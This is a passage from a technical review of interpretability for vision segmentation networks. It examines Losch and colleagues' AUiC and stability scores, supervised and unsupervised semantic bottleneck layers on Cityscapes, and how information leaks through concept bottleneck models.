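If the thresholds span a range of length one, as they do for channels with values between 0 and 1, Λ(k) is the average balanced mIoU over all thresholds. If a channel only takes the values 0 and 1, every threshold between them gives the same mask, so the average equals the maximum and S is 1. If a channel reaches a balanced mIoU of 0.7 at its best threshold but averages only 0.52, the numerator is 0.04 and the denominator is 0.4, so S is 0.1.

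Losch and colleagues measured S for several layers at early, middle and late points in a segmentation network, and averaged the results over their datasets. They compared the original layers with plain bottlenecks, which are only narrow, and with two designs of their own. In the supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB), the channels learn named concepts. In the unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB), the channels compete until only one in each group is active at a location.

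| Location | Original | Plain bottleneck | SSB | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 (early) | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.047 | 0.938 |
| Stage 4 (middle) | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.099 | 0.945 |
| Pyramid module (late) | 0.099 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.947 |

The USB's scores follow almost directly from its design, because its channels output only 0 or 1. The scores don't show that the channels are meaningful, since a channel that outputs 1 on both wheels and shop signs, and 0 elsewhere, would also be perfectly stable. Losch and colleagues also added a softmax to the SSB's output, which doubled its stability to 0.20 but cut its AUiC by a factor of three, to 0.07.

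The low values in the other columns are more informative because they show that the matches AUiC finds in ordinary layers and SSBs hold only over a narrow range of thresholds. At lower thresholds, the same channels also respond to other things. For example, a channel that fires strongly on wheels and weakly on shop signs can contribute a lot to AUiC, because a high enough threshold excludes the response to signs, which only S would reveal.

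### Annotated parts of street scenes

Any score of this kind needs images with annotated concepts. Losch and colleagues built their bottlenecks for Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 labelled classes such as road, car and person. These classes are too coarse to reveal a channel that detects wheels. Broden, the dataset used in Network Dissection, has finer concepts, but most of its images look nothing like the street scenes the networks were trained on.

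They therefore annotated 100 randomly chosen Cityscapes pictures themselves to make Cityscapes-Parts, which has 40 labels, most of them for parts. The labels cover the wheels, windows, mirrors, headlights and tail lights of vehicles, the heads, torsos, arms and legs of people, and the doors, walls, windows, stairs and roofs of buildings. There are separate labels for plain road, cobbled road and road markings, and for advertisements, which often hide the buildings behind them. Of the 40 concepts, 37 appear in more than ten pictures. An earlier workshop paper by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, had used only 11 coarsely annotated pictures with 38 concepts.

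Losch and colleagues computed AUiC separately on the Cityscapes classes, Cityscapes-Parts and 729 Broden concepts. The Cityscapes-Parts labels contain no colours, shadows or textures, so a channel that detects dark patches under cars could be obvious to a person and still score close to zero on them.

### What the new score repairs

Losch and colleagues' first objection to Network Dissection, that its scale gives a false sense of security, is convincing. A layer looks perfect if every channel passes, but a channel needs an IoU of only 0.04 to pass. With AUiC, a layer of channels that barely pass scores about 0.04 if the concepts are small, and only a layer with perfect masks can score 1.

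The second objection is that Network Dissection can set a bad threshold for channels with unusual values. Suppose a USB channel outputs 1 at 3% of locations and 0 elsewhere. The top 0.5% of its values are all 1, so Network Dissection sets its threshold to 1. If the mask contains only values above the threshold, it is empty and the channel matches nothing. Any threshold between 0 and 1 would give the correct mask, and the search in AUiC finds one. Including values equal to the threshold would correct this channel's mask, but it would make the mask wrong for a channel that is active at only 0.1% of locations. That channel's threshold is 0, so its mask would include every pixel in the dataset.

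On a USB with 25 channels, Network Dissection with its default settings assigned a concept to only 4, while the method of Losch and colleagues assigned one to 20. They don't say how high a channel's balanced mIoU must be for it to be assigned a concept. If any value above 0.5 is enough, the new test is much easier to pass than the old one, and some of the 16 extra channels may match their concepts poorly. Still, Network Dissection can return an empty mask for a perfectly clear channel, and the search fixes that defect. Oikarinen and colleagues also found it hard to choose one rule for turning activations into masks that works for all channels.

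The third objection is the size bias. Losch and colleagues tested their remedy on an SSB, where they knew which concept each channel had learned. The table gives the two best matches for four channels.

| Concept in training | Best matches by plain IoU | Best matches by balanced mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Person's hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
| Lamp shade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
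| Person's foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

Plain IoU favours the material "painted", which covers 1,087.5 pixels per picture on average, while "hair" covers only 93.8. Balanced mIoU only partly corrects this. The correct concept appears in every row, but it comes first only for the lamp shade and for wood, and the hair channel is labelled "person". The scores also add little to AUiC. Because the floor is 0.5, a balanced mIoU of 0.57 contributes 0.14, and 0.53 contributes only 0.06.

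The comparison also seems to change more than the overlap measure. A balanced mIoU of 0.55 for "hair" means that the two IoUs add up to about 1.10. Since the background IoU can't exceed 1, the plain IoU for "hair" must be at least about 0.10 at that threshold. That is higher than the 0.07 for "torso", so plain IoU with the same search would not have put "torso" first. The same is true for the lamp shade. The plain-IoU column must therefore come from different thresholds, perhaps the fixed ones of Network Dissection, or from a different way of pooling pixels. The experiment supports the whole procedure over the old one, but the threshold search may account for more of the improvement than the balancing does.

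In a second test, Losch and colleagues showed four SSB channels from another segmentation network, MS-OCRNet, and took the labels from Cityscapes-Parts. The channels had learned a person's arm, eye, ear and back. Network Dissection labelled the ear channel "torso" and the other three "leg". The new procedure labelled the eye and ear channels "head" and the arm and back channels "torso". Cityscapes-Parts has no labels for eyes, ears or backs, so the new procedure's labels for those three channels are the best available. It does have a label for arms, so "torso" is a mistake for the arm channel, and the label is again that of a larger neighbouring part.

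### When the two scores disagree

AUiC and the number of unique detectors can rank two layers in opposite orders. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 channels, 50 of which each match a different concept with an IoU of 0.05, while the rest match nothing. The second has 20 channels, which together match 10 concepts with an IoU of 0.6. Assume all the concepts are small, so the background IoU is close to 1.

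| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1,000 | 20 |
| Matching channels | 50 | 20 |
| IoU of each match | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Unique detectors | 50 | 10 |
| AUiC | 0.0025 | 0.6 |

The first layer is five times as inspectable as the second by the count, but the second is 240 times as inspectable as the first by AUiC. That 240 is the product of a factor of 12 from stronger matches and a factor of 20 from the larger share of channels that match anything.

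The second layer is clearly better for someone who opens a channel at random and wants to know what it represents. The first layer has traces of more concepts, but with an IoU of 0.05, even the matching channels respond mostly to other things. AUiC gives the more sensible result here, though its two factors need separate justifications. Strong matches are good in any layer, while the share of channels that match matters only if a person has to look through all of them.

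Now suppose the wide layer instead has 100 excellent channels, each with an IoU of 0.6 for a different concept, and 900 that match nothing. Its AUiC is 0.06. A layer of 20 channels that all detect roads with an IoU of 0.6 scores 0.6, although it can't show whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. Counting unique detectors ranks the layers better here, because the wide layer has 100 and the narrow layer has 1.

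The example combines two weaknesses of AUiC. It doesn't penalize duplicates, because Losch and colleagues let any number of channels share a concept, and it favors narrow layers, because it is an average. Deleting the 900 useless channels would raise the wide layer's score from 0.06 to 0.6 without making any of the remaining channels clearer. This fits the authors' aim of reducing the number of channels, but it complicates their comparisons between bottlenecks with a few dozen channels and original layers with up to 4,096. A higher AUiC can mean better channels, fewer useless ones, or both. Reporting the number of unique concepts and the sum of the contributions alongside the average would separate these effects.

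### Several meanings and missing names

AUiC gives partial credit to polysemantic channels. Suppose a channel's mask covers exactly the 100 wheel pixels and the 100 shop-sign pixels in a dataset of 10,000 pixels. Its IoU for "wheel" is 100/200, and its contribution is about 0.49. The hair channel from the first example, which has a single meaning but ragged edges, would contribute only 0.365, even though a person would probably find it easier to interpret. AUiC can't distinguish a channel with two clean meanings from one with a single imprecise meaning. S doesn't distinguish them in this case either, because a channel with two equally strong meanings can be perfectly stable.

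Balanced mIoU does better on the failures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested for. Their 18 scores did not include it, but they did include balanced accuracy, which failed. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active pixels that carry the label and the share of inactive pixels that don't. Suppose a channel is active on exactly the ten pixels of its concept, out of 10,000, but the label also covers ten other pixels. Balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, less than the smallest drop that Oikarinen and colleagues count as noticeable, because the ten wrongly labelled pixels are few compared with the thousands of correctly unlabelled ones. Balanced mIoU falls from 1 to about 0.75, and the channel's AUiC contribution falls by half. Both fall by about as much if the label instead loses half of its ten pixels. AUiC can therefore detect labels that are too broad or too narrow, at least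 on ideal channels.

Like Network Dissection, the AUiC can't detect a concept that nobody annotated. The choice of concepts can also determine which design scores highest. Losch and colleagues found that SSBs had the highest AUiC on Broden, while USBs aligned much better with the Cityscapes classes. An AUiC is only meaningful together with the list of concepts used to compute it, and scores from different lists are not comparable.

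### Scoring on the pictures used for the search

The procedure chooses each channel's threshold and concept to maximise the balanced mIoU, then reports that maximum on the same pictures, so some of the maximum will be luck. On Cityscapes-Parts, it can choose from 40 concepts and any number of thresholds for each channel, but has only 100 pictures. The pixels within a picture are not independent evidence, because activations and objects both come in patches. One patch of activation that happens to lie on a rare object can cover much of that object's total area.

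The remedy is to hold out some of the pictures, choose the threshold and the concept on the rest, and compute the balanced mIoU on the held-out ones. Matches that came from luck would mostly disappear, while a channel that really detects wheels would keep its score. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise argue that, for explanations in general, a label should be evaluated on different pictures from those used to find it. Cityscapes-Parts is small for this purpose, since an even split would leave only about six pictures in each half for a concept that appears in a dozen.

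A null baseline would also show what score a layer gets when it carries no relevant information. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, examined this for scores that compare learned channels with the known factors behind synthetic data. One common score pairs each factor with a channel so that the correlations are as high as possible. With half as many channels as samples, and as many factors as channels, it gave pure noise 0.83, because the best of many accidental correlations is high when samples are few. A regression score fitted on 80% of the data and evaluated on the rest stayed near zero, but another score with the same split still rose moderately on noise. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation next to that of the real one.

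They did not test AUiC, and their numbers don't carry over. AUiC searches over concepts and thresholds for each channel, and its floor of 0.5 removes many weak accidental matches. Because AUiC is an average, extra noise channels don't raise its expected score. This is an advantage over counting unique detectors, which favors wide layers because every extra channel is another chance for a lucky match.

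A useful null baseline for AUiC would pair each picture's activation maps with the annotations of a different picture. This would also expose channels that depend on position. For example, street photographs taken from a car nearly always have the road at the bottom. Suppose the road covers 40% of each picture, and a channel is always active on the bottom 40%. If four fifths of that area is road, the concept IoU is 0.67, the background IoU is 0.76, and the channel contributes 0.43 to AUiC. A held-out split would not catch this, because the road is at the bottom in those pictures too. With mismatched annotations, the channel would score about the same as before, which would show that it doesn't depend on what is in the picture. Randomly rotating the layer, as Bau and colleagues did, would instead test how much of the score depends on the particular channels that training produced. Losch and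 colleagues' published procedure includes neither a held-out split nor a null baseline.

AUiC does not seem to have become a standard measure. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) adapts it, keeping the integration over all cut-offs but changing several features criticised above. It chooses labels on one part of Broden and scores them on another, and it adds up the channels' scores instead of averaging them, so that layers of different widths can be compared. It also returns to plain IoU and adds a second score that counts each concept only once. The two scores ranked a supervised and an unsupervised method in opposite orders.

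## Bottleneck layers trained on named concepts

Losch and colleagues devised AUiC to test two kinds of layer they had built. In one, the supervised semantic bottleneck (SSB), the designers decide in advance which concept each channel should represent. The team tried it on the segmentation of Cityscapes street scenes because this task usually takes very large networks, and engineers who put such networks in self-driving cars have good reason to inspect them.

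### Two street-scene networks

Cityscapes has 2,975 training and 500 validation images. The case study uses two segmentation networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. Both build on ResNet-101, which has 512 channels after stage 3, 1,024 after stage 4 and 2,048 after stage 5. PSPNet then applies a pyramid module, which adds to each location summaries of larger regions, up to the whole image, and outputs 4,096 channels. MS-OCRNet instead combines each pixel's features with those of the object it seems to belong to, at several image scales.

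Losch and colleagues trained both networks using only the finely annotated images. They measured accuracy with segmentation mIoU, not the balanced mIoU used in AUiC. PSPNet reached 77.6%, close to the official 78.4%. MS-OCRNet reached 79.6%, well below the 85.1% that its developers got from a fuller training scheme with more data. The comparisons below show how much accuracy each network loses when a bottleneck is added under equal training, though the MS-OCRNet baseline is below the best known result.

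### One layer for parts, one for materials

An SSB consists of two 1x1 convolutions side by side, one with 59 channels for parts and one with 11 for materials. If x holds all the incoming channels at one location, the outputs are

parts(x) = W(p) · x + b(p)

materials(x) = W(m) · x + b(m)

The next stage receives only these 70 numbers. Parts and materials need separate layers because the same pixel can show both a wheel and rubber.

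The concept labels come from Broden+, a revised version of Broden with pixel annotations for 377 parts and materials. Losch and colleagues picked 70 that seemed relevant to streets. They include brick, glass and skin, the doors and roofs of buildings, and 14 parts of a person, including the eyebrows. Cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorbikes each have their own wheel channel. An earlier version of the work, *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019), explained that the list leaves out whole objects such as "car" because a bottleneck made of those would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer.

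Training has two phases. In the first, only the SSB's weights change, and the training pictures come from Broden+. Softmax turns the 59 part channels into shares, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct part's share. On a wheel pixel, a "wheel" share of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.40, and a share of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.41. The material channels have their own loss. In the second phase, Losch and colleagues froze the SSB and everything before it, replaced the first convolution of the next stage with one that accepts 70 channels, and retrained all the later layers on Cityscapes. These layers receive the raw sums, which can be any positive or negative number, instead of the softmax shares.

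### Costs and gains

The table shows segmentation mIoU on the validation pictures with an SSB at different points in each network.

| Location of the SSB | Channels replaced by 70 | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| Stage 3 | 512 | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| Stage 5 | 2,048 | – | 77.3% |
| Pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7% | – |

At stage 4, PSPNet lost 0.2 points although the SSB removed 93% of the channels. Losch and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs, so a gap this small may be noise. The loss was largest at the pyramid module, where few layers remain to make up for what the bottleneck discards. In the 2019 version, which used slightly different training, PSPNet also scored lower when the SSB was placed later, with 76.2% at stage 4, 72.8% at the pyramid module and 65.1% at the second-to-last layer.

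In return, the SSBs had a higher AUiC than the original layers at every location and on all three sets of concepts. On Broden, the score rose from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 in the later layers. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the SSB, because it learned its concepts from Broden+ and AUiC favours narrow layers. A score of 0.2 is still low for a layer where every channel has a concept by design. For small concepts, it corresponds to an average IoU of about 0.2.

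The activation maps give a similar impression. In MS-OCRNet's SSB after stage 5, car wheels, bicycle wheels, car windows, legs and torsos each stand out in a different channel. After stage 4, the maps look only slightly more orderly than those of the original layer.

Even imperfect channels can help an engineer see why a network failed. In the 2019 version, PSPNet labelled some construction beacons as people with over 90% confidence. The "skin" channel was more than four standard deviations above its average at those pixels, probably because of the beacons' colour. In another picture, the network labelled a person in a doorway as part of the building. The channels for leg, torso and foot hardly responded, which suggests that the earlier layers had lost the information. The two failures need different repairs, and an engineer could not have distinguished them from the final output alone.

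### When irrelevant concepts work too

To test whether a bottleneck's performance depends on which named concepts it is trained on, Losch and colleagues trained bottlenecks at PSPNet's pyramid module with 6 to 86 concepts. They picked one series of concept sets by hand for relevance to streets and drew the other at random from the remaining concepts in Broden+. With few concepts, the relevant ones gave higher pixel accuracy. In the 2019 version, the advantage was clearest below about 60 concepts and negligible at 86. Losch and colleagues conjectured that a set that large has more concepts than the task needs.

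This would explain why adding more relevant concepts stops helping, but not why 86 irrelevant ones do about as well. A more likely explanation is that a channel's name only loosely limits its content. A channel trained on the backs of chairs is still a weighted sum of 4,096 features that PSPNet learned from street scenes. It outputs a number at every location of a street photograph, and later layers can learn to associate a certain combination of these numbers with "road". With enough channels, they can recover most of the information they need, whatever the channels are named. A bottleneck with random weights would be a useful control, but Losch and colleagues did not report one.

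Another result in Losch and colleagues' 2019 version supports the same conclusion. They trained pyramid bottlenecks of five sizes, and segmentation mIoU rose with the number of concepts, from 26.0% with 6 to 65.1% with 36, 72.8% with 70, 76.0% with 162 and 76.4% with all 377, which include furniture and domestic appliances. Going from 162 to 70 removed concepts related to animals and lowered mIoU by 3.2 points, although street scenes contain few animals, so those channels probably carried something other than their names suggest.

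In the same paper, Losch and colleagues also report evidence in favour of the named concepts. They zeroed all positive values in the channels related to one class and measured that class's IoU again.

| Channels set to zero | IoU of the class before | After, SSB at stage 4 | After, SSB at the pyramid module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 91.4% | 0.0% | 25.5% |
| Car | 93.9% | 0.0% | 25.7% |
| Motorbike | 63.2% | 8.9% | 22.4% |
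| Bicycle | 74.1% | 7.7% | 39.1% |

The network depends on these channels. Most other classes changed little, though some related ones changed more. Zeroing the building channels at stage 4, for example, reduced the IoU for "wall" from 51.4% to 2.8%, probably because the network now labelled buildings as walls. At the pyramid module, about a quarter of the IoU for buildings and cars remained without any positive evidence for their parts. The remaining information must have come from channels with other names or from negative values in the same channels, which Losch and colleagues left unchanged.

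### Text, scores and rotated channels

*Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) replaces the image with text. One model writes a caption. A second generates questions about the picture one at a time, each depending on the answers so far, and a third answers them. An encoder turns the caption, questions and answers into a vector of 512 numbers, which the system uses to classify the picture or retrieve similar ones. Compared with methods that use image features directly, performance was 5% lower on multi-label classification and 10% higher on retrieval. A person can read everything that passes through the bottleneck. But the model that picks the questions sees the image and learns from the task, so its choice of question may carry information about the picture that the answer does not express.

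Concept bottleneck models, which Losch and colleagues consider the closest relative of the SSB, keep one score per concept for the whole image. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that first predicts concepts such as "bone spurs present" from an X-ray, then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and let the model recompute the diagnosis. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues found accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. Such a model can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the second half learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of an already trained first half. In joint training, both halves learn together, so errors in the final answer also change the concept scores. The SSB's two phases amount to sequential training, applied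 at every location of the image instead of once per image.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, left the width of the layer alone and rotated it. Their module takes the place of batch normalisation. It first whitens the channels, which means that it shifts and mixes them until each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. Whitened channels stay whitened under any rotation, so the module is free to pick the rotation that best lines up the channels with concepts. For each concept *j*, the designers supply a set of example pictures, which can come from a different dataset. Training then looks for perpendicular directions q(1), …, q(k) that maximise

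Σ over concepts j of the average of q(j) · z over the examples of concept j

where z is the whitened vector for a picture. Suppose a layer has two channels, and wheel pictures average (0.6, 0.8) and foliage pictures (−0.8, 0.6) after whitening. Taking these two vectors as the new directions puts the wheel pictures at (1, 0) and the foliage pictures at (0, 1), so each concept has a channel to itself.

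Concept whitening reverses the experiment of Bau and colleagues, who used a random rotation to destroy the match between channels and concepts. Chen and colleagues say that the modified network matches the original's accuracy after at most one more pass through the training data. The directions have to be perpendicular, though, so concepts that usually occur together, such as wheels and cars, can't both line up perfectly with theirs. In early layers, the channel for "airplane" responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, because those layers can't represent anything more complex. Concept whitening is not a bottleneck, since the later layers still use all the channels without a named concept. An SSB has no such channels, so all the information its later layers receive about the picture passes through named channels.

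### What a true label leaves out

That claim is weaker than it seems if a channel carries information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. For example, three channels for "wheel", "window" and "leg" might read 8, 2 and 1 at one location and 8, −1 and 3 at another. A person would correctly read both locations as "wheel". But the later layers also receive the other two values, and can learn that the first pattern occurs on cars and the second on bicycles. The wheel channel can also leak the type of vehicle by itself if it reads 8 on one kind and 6 on another, in which case its label is correct but incomplete.

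Softmax removes much of this extra information. For both patterns above, it gives "wheel" a share of at least 0.99 and each of the other concepts less than 0.01. When Losch and colleagues trained the pyramid SSB with softmax on its outputs, segmentation mIoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. They mention this only as the reason for leaving softmax out. The drop suggests that the later layers rely heavily on exact values that a person looking for the most active concept would ignore.

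Two other explanations are possible. Some of the lost information may be legitimate, since a weak response to a blurry wheel can carry accurate information about the wheel. Softmax also forces the responses for the 59 parts to sum to 1 at every location, even where none of the parts is present, and it may make the later layers harder to train.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. CUB is a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the usual version has 112 concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. Each concept score is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The angle indicates how well the image fits the concept, but the lengths accounted for 99.7%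 of the variation in scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths at 1, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, a difference that checking the concepts alone would have missed.

### Measuring leakage

Most measures of leakage use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives two formulas. Concept-task leakage compares what the predicted concept ĉ(i) and the true concept c(i) reveal about the class y:

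CTL(i) = max(0, (I(ĉ(i); y) − I(c(i); y)) / H(y))

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. Suppose the class is "car" or "bus" with equal probability, so that H(y) is 1 bit, and wheels are visible in every picture. The true label "wheel" then reveals nothing about the class. If the channel's exact value always separates cars from buses, it reveals 1 bit, and the leakage is 1. Inter-concept leakage compares pairs of concepts in the same way:

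ICL(i, j) = max(0, (I(ĉ(i); ĉ(j)) − I(c(i); c(j))) / √(H(ĉ(i)) H(ĉ(j))))

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both for four kinds of concept model, with one training run each.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

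A CEM represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score, which leaves more room for extra information. The energy-based model has almost no leakage by these measures, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model predicts the class from its concepts alone.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more simply, as the accuracy a model achieves beyond that of the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues allows a rough estimate for CUB. The best classifier they trained on the true concept labels of each photograph identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while a jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same kind of labels reached 58.2%. The difference of about 21 points is not all leakage,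 because a single person annotated each photograph and the labels contain errors. Saralajew and colleagues call their classifier's accuracy a reference and not a ceiling.

They also looked for the source of the extra information by training a linear classifier on the frozen concept scores. The classifier identified 72% of the birds when the scores came from a ResNet-50 that could use the whole bird, 43% when each score could depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% when the patches were 9 by 9 pixels. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%, because small patches cut off shapes and patterns. The researchers caution that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size. Still, a score for "red wing" seems to contain a good deal of information about the rest of the bird.

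The SSB can have the same problem. A 1x1 convolution covers one location, but its input features already summarise a large area, and after the pyramid module they summarise the whole picture. This may be why an SSB placed after that module kept so much of its IoU for buildings and cars when Losch and colleagues removed the positive evidence for building and car parts.

### Proposed remedies

The most obvious remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the later layers. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an improvised form of the information bottleneck, a more general principle that a representation should keep all the information about its concept and nothing else. Rounding helps less than one might expect. The usual version of CUB gives all photographs of a species the same concept labels, whether or not the part is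 visible. With those labels, rounding a concept bottleneck model's scores lowered the linear classifier's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%, because a pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can still identify the species. With labels for each photograph, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

Joint training can also cause leakage. In the version with 33-pixel patches, it raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The SSB avoids this source of leakage because its weights are frozen before the later layers are trained on the task. Those layers can still use any information the channels already carry, but training them can't add more.

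*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence each other and the final answer, and reports less leakage as a result. In a street-scene network, such a restriction might keep the "eyebrow" channel from affecting the score for "truck". The SSB has no such restriction.

Better labels can also help. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that concept scores did not depend on meaningful parts of the image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, suspected that the training data caused this and tested the idea on pictures of three playing cards, with one concept per card. When the cards appeared in many combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for most concepts lay on the right card.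 When certain cards always appeared together, such as the two, three and four of hearts, the model could not learn which was which, and the evidence was mostly in the wrong places. Broden+ labels pixels, so the SSB's training labels include where a wheel is, which image-level labels do not.

However, removing all leakage may not be desirable. Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a model with an incomplete set of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. The SSB's set is incomplete, since none of its 59 parts belongs to the Cityscapes classes for traffic signs, fences and poles. If the network had stopped recognising even one of these classes, its segmentation mIoU would have dropped by several points, but at stage 4 PSPNet lost only 0.2. The later layers must therefore recognise traffic signs from combinations of other concepts,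 such as metal and plastic, or from information that the channel names don't cover, and an engineer can't tell which by inspecting the 70 channels.

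## Layers in which channels compete to be active

An SSB needs annotated concepts, and the layers after it can use exact channel values that the concept names don't explain. The second design of Losch and colleagues, the unsupervised semantic bottleneck (USB), needs no annotations. Once it is trained, each channel outputs 1 where it is the most active in its group and 0 everywhere else, so later layers don't receive the exact values. Training doesn't assign concepts to channels. The idea is that channels will specialise anyway if they can't share a location with others, and that a person can then name each one by looking at where it is active.

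### From softmax to a single active channel

A USB consists of one or more 1x1 convolutions side by side, each with its own group of channels. For example, "4×50" means four groups of 50 channels. The USB applies softmax within each group at every image location. The channels compete only in the sense that one channel's share can rise only if the others' shares fall. The USB passes these shares on to the next stage, whereas the SSB uses softmax only to compute its training loss. The image classifier PIP-Net also applies a softmax across channels at each image patch.

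Softmax alone can leave the shares spread over many channels, so Losch and colleagues tried two ways to concentrate them. One is to add the entropy of the shares, averaged over all locations and multiplied by 0.1, to the training loss. The other is to divide the activations by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(k) = exp(a(k)/T) / Σ exp(a(j)/T)

Here a(k) is the activation of channel k, p(k) is its share, and the sum runs over all channels j in the group. Suppose the three channels for wheels, windows and foliage have activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 at one location.

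| Temperature | Wheel | Window | Foliage | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy at T = 1 is close to 1.10, the maximum for three channels, which occurs when their shares are equal. At T = 0.01, the wheel channel's share is almost 1, although its activation is only slightly higher than the window channel's.

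A network that started at such a low temperature would be hard to train, because a channel with a share near zero gets almost no signal about how to change. Losch and colleagues therefore started at T = 1 and lowered the temperature to 0.01 during training, which is known as annealing. The formula printed in their article contains a slip. With their settings, it would start at 1.99 and end at 1. The corrected schedule is

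T = T_end + (T_0 − T_end) · (1 − t/τ)^γ

where t is the current training step, τ is the number of steps that the annealing takes, T_0 = 1, T_end = 0.01 and γ = 10. The high exponent makes the temperature drop fast, to 0.36 after a tenth of the steps, 0.12 after a fifth and 0.011 halfway through. From then on, each channel's share is close to 0 or 1 at most locations, and training probably changes the later layers more than the USB itself.

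The layers before the USB keep their weights from the original network. The USB and the layers after it are trained together on the ordinary segmentation task.

### Replacing softmax with argmax

To test whether the trained channels work alone, Losch and colleagues replaced softmax with argmax, which sets the most active channel in each group to 1 and the rest to 0. Accuracy should hardly change if the later layers use only the most active channel, but should fall if they also use the smaller softmax values of the others. The table shows the segmentation mIoU of PSPNet with each kind of USB.

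| Location | Channels | Entropy penalty, softmax | Entropy penalty, argmax | Annealing, softmax | Annealing, argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 73.0% | 0.1% | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 74.0% | 36.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 75.7% | 32.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 76.0% | 25.8% | 75.8% | 75.5% |

With softmax, the annealed networks and those trained with an entropy penalty are about equally accurate. Replacing softmax with argmax lowers the annealed networks' accuracy by at most 1.9 points, while the best network with an entropy penalty loses half its accuracy and the worst loses nearly all.

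The likely reason is that small shares can still carry information when entropy is low. Suppose one channel has a share of 0.98 at two locations, and the remaining 0.02 belongs to the window channel at the first and the foliage channel at the second. The entropy is only 0.10 at both, but a later layer can multiply the small shares by 50 and tell the locations apart. Annealing prevents this by making the small shares too small to use. At T = 0.01, a channel whose activation is 0.1 below the winner's gets a share of 0.00005. A stronger penalty might also have worked, but Losch and colleagues report only a weight of 0.1.

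The same problem occurs in language models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes softmax linear units (SoLU), which multiply each activation by its softmax share. Activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 would become 0.43, 0.28 and 0.06. SoLU produced more units with a single meaning, but the suppressed units remained polysemantic. Layer normalisation, a later step that rescales the activations, could also amplify the suppressed units again. Someone who looked only at the strong activations of such a layer would miss information that the model still uses.

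Argmax passes on only which channel in a group won, so later layers have no exact values to amplify, which prevents the leakage that affects SSBs. A single group of 50 channels can carry at most 5.6 bits per location. However, a USB channel can still be active on both wheels and shop signs, and later layers can tell the two apart from the pattern of winners at neighbouring locations.

### How many channels remain

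Many USB channels never win anywhere in the validation images. The table shows the number of channels that win at least once and the segmentation mIoU with argmax. "Late" means after the pyramid module in PSPNet and after stage 5 in MS-OCRNet.

| Location | Channels | PSPNet, active | PSPNet, mIoU | MS-OCRNet, active | MS-OCRNet, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No USB | – | all | 77.6% | all | 79.6% |
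| Stage 3 | 2×50 | 33 | 71.7% | 17 | 76.0% |
| Stage 3 | 4×50 | 60 | 73.3% | 48 | 77.4% |
| Stage 4 | 1×50 | 18 | 72.4% | 12 | 75.9% |
| Stage 4 | 2×10 | 16 | 75.0% | 11 | 77.5% |
| Stage 4 | 2×50 | 14 | 75.5% | 20 | 77.3% |
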